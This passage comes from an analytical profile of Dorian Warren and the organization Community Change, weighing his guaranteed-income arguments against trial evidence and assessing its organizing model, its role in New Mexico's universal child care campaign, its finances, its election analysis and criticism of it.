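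The three authors pointed to changes in the labor market after the government sent out about $850 billion in cash during the pandemic. More than 3 percent of private-sector workers quit their jobs in April 2021, the highest rate on record, and real wages in retail rose about 4.6 percent in two years. They cited 442 strikes and other labor actions so far in 2021, up from 172 in all of 2020 and 52 in 2019. They conceded that it might be too early to draw conclusions. Employers were also hiring rapidly as the economy reopened, which would have pushed up wages and quits even without the payments. The counts of labor actions came from a Cornell University tracker that launched only in 2021 and may have missed many earlier actions.

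Quitting is also different from striking. A union pays strike benefits only to members who stay out, whereas a guaranteed income would also go to workers who cross the picket line or leave for a better job. If leaving is easier than organizing, cash may lead workers to quit one at a time, and the old job will improve only if the employer can't fill it. Petitions for union elections rose by 58 percent in the first half of the 2022 fiscal year, according to the Economic Security Project, but union density fell from 10.3 percent in 2019 to 10.1 percent in 2022. At the Aspen event, Smiley described a fund that is closer to a real strike fund, because it gives money to workers who are organizing their workplaces. Warren doesn't expect cash to replace unions, and said at the same event that a guaranteed income would never pass or last without a strong labor movement.

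Other critics on the left, such as Zamora (2018) in *The Case Against a Basic Income*, warn that a payment too small to let people refuse work might push wages down. Warren answers that people with cash can turn down a bad job, quit or ask for a raise. This is plausible for a large payment, but Zamora may be right about a small one. A wage subsidy of the kind Brookings recommends is even more likely to hold wages down, since people have to take a job to get it.

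### What the trials found

Trials of guaranteed income can show whether recipients work less, but not whether the policy would raise wages, because an employer won't raise everyone's pay when only one or two of its workers receive a check.

In Stockton, California, 125 people received $500 a month for two years starting in February 2019. The organizers chose them at random from neighborhoods where the median income was no higher than the city's. After a year, the share with full-time jobs had risen from 28 to 40 percent, compared with a rise from 32 to 37 percent in a control group of 200. Foster told the Aspen audience that recipients had found full-time work at double the control group's rate. Their increase was more than twice as large, but the groups ended only three percentage points apart, or about four people out of 125. Advocates who presented the result to the New Mexico Legislature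 cited only the 40 percent figure, which makes the effect look much larger. There was no sign that people stopped working, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest decline.

A much larger trial did find a decline in work. OpenResearch, a nonprofit, gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments reduced the share of people in the labor force by two percentage points and working time by 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower than the control group's. But they received $11,400 a year more in payments, so their total income was still almost $10,000 a year higher.

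The small drop in work is not very damaging to Warren's argument. People who can refuse bad jobs will sometimes work less, and if enough of them do, employers have to offer more, so critics can't easily claim both that cash makes people work less and that it drives wages down. A more serious problem for Warren is that the researchers found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and could rule out even small gains. Three years of $1,000 a month should have been enough for some people to hold out for something better. A permanent payment, or one that reached everybody in a local labor market, might work differently, but the trial doesn't support the claim that cash leads to better jobs.

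Results from 2025 were mixed as well. In Germany, people living alone who had received €1,200 a month for three years kept working about 40 hours a week, as much as the comparison group. They already had health insurance and mostly moderate incomes, so low-income Americans may respond differently. In the United States, the Baby's First Years trial gave low-income mothers either $333 or $20 a month and found no clear improvement in development at age four among children whose mothers received the larger amount.

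### Cost and the step from trials to policy

People who receive money in a trial don't pay the taxes that a universal program would require. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than two fifths of what the federal government spent in 2025. The Brookings memo says a universal basic income would be extremely expensive and do little about inequality, but its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. Warren's 2016 brief proposes taxing the wealthy, carbon and financial trades, and moving money out of criminal justice, all of which could reduce inequality. But its section on basic income gives no payment amount, so readers can't check whether these sources would cover it.

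An income limit lowers the program's cost but could discourage work. If a program takes back 50 cents of each additional dollar someone earns, a worker who earns another $100 keeps only $50, even before taxes. The Stockton and OpenResearch trials did not reduce payments as people earned more, so they did not measure this effect.

Warren wants states and cities to turn their trials into permanent programs. At the Aspen event he praised Toni Preckwinkle, president of the Cook County Board in his hometown, for seeking permanent funding for the county's trial. The trial paid 3,250 households $500 a month for two years. Cook County's 2026 budget includes $7.5 million for guaranteed income. At $500 a month, that would support at most 1,250 households for a year, in a county of about five million people.

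### Automation and AI

Warren's argument for a basic income doesn't depend on the forecast that machines will take workers' jobs, which people in the technology industry often cite in support of one. In the August 2016 brief he wrote that work would change rapidly in the coming decades and that Black Americans and other disadvantaged groups would probably bear the brunt, "no matter how profound those changes are." The Economic Security Project's founding statement that December mentioned automation, but more than 100 people signed it, and Warren's own comment at the launch was about working families and the need for research. According to the October 2017 text, changes in work would hurt Black Americans disproportionately, but a basic income would also help those who already can't find work.

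At the Aspen event in March 2023, Warren objected to the common story that "a few Silicon Valley tech giants" had thought up guaranteed income to deal with robots and automation. He traced the idea to Thomas Paine in the 1790s and gave most of the credit for the modern movement to Black women on welfare, who organized for a guaranteed income in the 1960s and pressed Martin Luther King Jr. to support it. Warren placed these women mainly in the South, although Johnnie Tillmon, the leader he named, organized in Los Angeles. Later in the discussion, Foster asked Bahat about generative AI and ChatGPT, and Bahat answered that nobody could predict which workers AI would displace and that everyone therefore needed a stable floor.

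## Leading Community Change

Leaders of the civil rights, labor and anti-poverty movements founded Community Change in 1968 as a memorial to Senator Robert F. Kennedy, who had died that June. It gives local groups of low-income people money, training, policy advice and help with publicity. The Ford Foundation, one of its funders, counts more than 200 of these groups. Unlike the affiliates of most national organizing networks, they stay independent and join Community Change for particular campaigns. Community Change also coordinates the Fair Immigration Reform Movement, a national coalition of immigrant rights groups.

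### From board member to co-president

Warren, a board member since 2008, became chair in June 2015, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *Center For Community Change*. He left the board in November 2016 to run the charity's political arm, Community Change Action. By then, Deepak Bhargava had led the charity for 14 years and made it a center of the immigrant rights movement. Bello reported that in June 2018 the board unanimously chose Warren to succeed Bhargava. Warren took over on November 7, the day after the midterm elections.

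Sources give different start dates for the joint presidency because Warren had shared the leadership in some form from the start. InfluenceWatch dates it to 2018. In August 2019 the boards appointed Lorella Praeli president of the political arm and vice president of the charity. Bello (2019), in *Community Change Action Announces Lorella Praeli As Its Next President*, already described her as co-leading the organization. The two became co-presidents of both bodies only in May 2021. Bello (2021), in *Community Change/Action Announces Lorella Praeli and Dorian Warren as Co-Presidents*, quoted a board chair who said the new titles matched how they had worked for the past year.

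Praeli came to Connecticut from Peru as a child and grew up undocumented. She had directed Hillary Clinton's outreach to Latino voters in 2016 and run immigration campaigns at the American Civil Liberties Union. The 2021 announcement did not list separate duties for the two presidents. Praeli appears to do more of the immigration work, including a tour of immigrant communities in 2025, while Warren often speaks about elections. Both speak for the child care campaign.

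### A theory of organizing

Warren and his colleagues think proposals to reduce poverty usually fail because too few organized people support them. Community Change's *Path to Power* is their plan to change this between 2018 and 2033.

The process starts with community organizing. A local group might recruit a mother who is angry about the price of child care and train her to lead. Before an election, the members talk to people who rarely vote. Afterward, they ask the winners for cheaper child care. If they get it, their lives improve, other people see a reason to join, and the group starts its next campaign with more members and better contacts in government.

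A legislator can turn down an expert lobbyist without losing any votes, though the lobbyist may know far more about child care subsidies than this mother does. Community Change also has policy staff and contacts in Washington, but it wants partner groups to guide how it uses them and says it is "not suited to be a traditional think tank." Filling a square or sending canvassers into a poor neighborhood in October is not enough either. The canvassers leave after the election, and the people they met have no group to join. In Ohio, Community Change helped a partner run its first voter drive in 2007, among Black residents of Cincinnati. By 2016 the partner was working statewide and registered 184,000 voters.

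Innovation Network's *Power Building in the Community Change Power in Places Initiative* (2021) describes a similar process at nine partner groups. Its evaluators concluded that confident individuals, a committed membership and influence over government strengthen one another. They based this conclusion on interviews, documents and a one-day visit to each group, and did not measure whether the groups changed any policy. They had worked with Community Change's staff since 2012, so they were not entirely outsiders.

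The weakest step is the last, in which a new policy strengthens the group that won it. The 1935 labor law helped unions gain dues-paying members, but free child care brings a local group no dues, and many parents who use it will never learn who campaigned for it. *Path to Power* concedes that community organizing depends too much on paid staff and a few outside funders. The plan also promised "bold, structural changes at the federal level" by 2025, but Congress cut Medicaid and food aid that year.

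### Universal child care in New Mexico

The theory has worked better in New Mexico, which in November 2025 became the first state to offer free child care to all families regardless of income. The fullest account is *Winning Universal Child Care in New Mexico* (2026), for which the progressive think tank Demos interviewed leaders of the campaign.

In 2008 a group of New Mexico advocates learned that Nebraska was paying for early education partly out of a state investment fund. New Mexico had a much bigger one, the Land Grant Permanent Fund, which invests revenue from oil and gas. To spend it on child care, they needed a constitutional amendment approved by the legislature, the voters and Congress. In 2010 a policy group, New Mexico Voices for Children, formed a coalition with other organizations, including Organizers in the Land of Enchantment (OLÉ), whose members are working families.

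The state House passed the proposal seven times, but it failed in the Senate each time. The main obstacle was John Arthur Smith, a Democrat who chaired the Finance Committee and opposed most new spending. The coalition marched, advertised, petitioned and lobbied for years without changing his mind. In 2020 OLÉ and several allies, working through a separate political coalition, backed primary challengers to five conservative Democratic senators. Four of the challengers won, including the one who ran against Smith. A Republican won Smith's seat that November, but Smith no longer controlled the committee, and the legislature approved the amendment in 2021.

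Parents and child care workers then spent seven months canvassing for the amendment. More than 70 percent of voters approved it in November 2022, and Congress approved it the next month.

Community Change began working with OLÉ in 2014, according to Community Change Action's *September 2025 Newsletter* (2025). It trained OLÉ to find supporters online and bring them to meetings, advised it on policy and strategy, and helped it reach voters in 2022. Demos's account of the campaign mentions only "national partners," without naming Community Change. OLÉ had joined the coalition before Community Change began helping it, and the coalition took its main ideas from Nebraska and from New York, where progressives had already beaten conservative Democrats in primaries. Others can also claim credit, including the Alliance for Early Success, which worked with OLÉ too, and the state's new early childhood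 department, whose work the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation's *New Mexico’s Path to Universal, No-Cost Childcare* emphasizes.

The 2022 canvass probably didn't decide the vote. Demos reports that the campaign aimed to reach 110,000 identified supporters, a third of the votes it needed, which implies a total of about 660,000 votes. Some 460,000 were in favor, so the amendment would have passed even if all 110,000 had voted against it. The primaries, which Community Change's newsletter doesn't mention, mattered more because they removed the senators who had kept the question off the ballot.

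Oil money also mattered. The amendment let the state draw more from the permanent fund each year, but New Mexico had also set up a separate early childhood fund in 2020 with $300 million. High oil and gas revenue and investment gains lifted that fund above $11 billion by January 2026, and its annual payout rose from $20 million to at least $500 million in four years. Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham could therefore afford to drop the income limit. Community Change can fairly claim to have strengthened one of the campaign's leading groups over many years, but there is no good evidence that the campaign would have failed without that support.

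### Finances and recent work

Community Change took in $43.6 million and spent $33.9 million in the year ending September 2024. It spent $18.3 million in the last year before Warren became president. Its income is erratic, falling from $54.8 million in 2020 to $16 million in 2022. The 2020 surplus was large enough to cover the deficits from 2021 to 2023, which totaled $27.4 million. The political arm is much smaller and spent $7.1 million in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofit filings.

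In their letter for the 2025 annual report, Warren and Praeli wrote that Community Change had consulted more than 500 people about health care and trained hundreds of parents and teachers to respond to immigration enforcement near schools. They also wrote that "we secured permanent funding" for Cook County's guaranteed income program. Community Change may have helped, but the county board voted for the money, and its president had wanted a permanent program for years.

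The letter also celebrates the Day Without Child Care, a protest Community Change Action has organized every May since 2022, in which child care providers close for a day to demand more public funding. WBUR (2023) reported that more than 700 providers in at least 20 states were taking part that year. Community Change Action counted 1,395 in 2025 (*The Largest One-Day Work Stoppage In Child Care Organizing History*) and more than 3,850 on May 11, 2026 (*The Largest Strike in Child Care Organizing History*). The 2026 count includes parents and people who "took action" without necessarily stopping work, so the protest may not have grown as much as these numbers suggest. The number of events fell from more than 100 to about 77.

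Many of the strikers own the businesses they close. BriTanya Brown, who ran a child care business in Stamford, Texas, told WBUR that she often had to choose between keeping the lights on and buying food. When Brown closes for a day, she takes the loss that a hotel's owner would take if housekeepers went on strike. Legislators will feel pressure only if the parents who have to stay home blame them rather than her. Community Change Action used the 2026 protest to start a national campaign for universal child care and planned a convention of parents and providers for that summer.

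### The elections of 2022 and 2024

Warren has explained recent elections in interviews with Capital & Main, a news site whose advisory board he was serving on in 2020. The day after the 2022 midterms, he said in one of them, *Dorian Warren on Why Armchair Pundits Got It Wrong*, that he was furious with commentators who had predicted a Republican wave. He thought they had overlooked the effect of year-round organizing and anger about the end of the constitutional right to abortion. He also said that many Black people, including his mother, vote because they see themselves as voters, whatever the issues that year.

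He was more critical of his own side after Donald Trump won in 2024. In Capital & Main's *Can Democrats Get Their Voters Off the Couch?*, he attributed the result largely to people who usually support Democrats but "stayed on the couch." Organizers had met many who felt nothing they did would matter. Warren thought the Biden administration had improved the economy in ways people didn't feel. He also blamed racism, sexism, conservative media and Kamala Harris's failure to distance herself from Biden, but admitted he didn't know which of these mattered most.

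Warren said Democrats had accepted the Republican argument on immigration by campaigning on border security. He wanted leaders to act like a thermostat, which changes the temperature, rather than a thermometer, which only reports it. This is a reasonable aim for an organizer with years to change people's minds, but a candidate has to win in November given what voters already believe.

Pew Research Center's *Behind Trump’s 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* supports only part of his explanation. Biden's 2020 voters were somewhat more likely than Trump's to stay home in 2024. But Trump also gained among Black and Hispanic voters, and nonvoters preferred him to Harris by 44 to 40 percent. Higher overall turnout would probably not have elected Harris. Warren could still argue for reaching infrequent Black and Latino voters, who probably lean more Democratic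 than nonvoters as a whole.

### Criticism

One objection to Community Change is that it may answer to its donors more than to the people it wants to organize. Contributions made up 98.4 percent of its income in 2024, and InfluenceWatch lists the Ford, W.K. Kellogg and Open Society foundations among its funders. Members of a hotel workers' union pay dues and can vote out their leaders, but a board chose Warren. Community Change can reply that poor people could hardly fund a national organization themselves, and that its partners have their own members and are free to stay out of its campaigns, though a partner that needs its money is less free to refuse. Relying on donors gives them the means to change Community Change's positions, but does not show that they have done so.

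The political arm has also been slow to answer questions about its accounts. CharityWatch withheld a letter grade in *Center for Community Change Action* (2026) because it was concerned that the organization might be reporting some fundraising costs as program spending. In December 2025, it asked what $782,698 in consultant fees had paid for. Community Change Action twice said it was preparing a response but had not sent one by March 30, 2026. CharityWatch did not find that the money had been misreported.

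Most of the evidence for Community Change's victories comes from the organization or its funders, and they sometimes claim too much. The Ford Foundation says it "propelled the Affordable Care Act into law," whereas *Path to Power* describes it as part of a broad coalition. The turnout figures have the same weakness. In 2024 a spokesperson said the organization had reached 2.5 million voters by knocking on doors, texting, emailing and calling. Community Change Action's *Building Community is Our Most Powerful Tool Against Trump’s Fascism* (2024) describes these as nearly 2.5 million "conversations."

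According to the same statement, Black, Latino and Asian American voters in the program voted early at higher rates than the statewide figures. But people who will talk to a canvasser may be more likely to vote anyway, and some early voters would otherwise have voted on Election Day. Community Change could measure its effect on turnout by leaving a random group of voters off its lists and comparing how many in each group vote. Dividing the credit for a law among the members of a coalition is harder.

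Conservatives see Community Change as a partisan operation. InfluenceWatch points to its liberal funders and to ten donations Warren made to Democratic candidates and allied groups between 2008 and 2024. The organization's 2025 annual report, which covers both the charity and its political arm, supports their case by referring to the "MAGA regime." The rules for charities and their political arms allow all of this. Warren argues that hostility to democracy within the Republican Party forced organizers to defend elections. He criticizes Democrats too, and OLÉ won in New Mexico by defeating several of them. Still, Community Change is plainly on one side in national elections, which could hurt its child care campaign in states such as Tennessee and Indiana, where it needs Republican legislators to vote for the funding.
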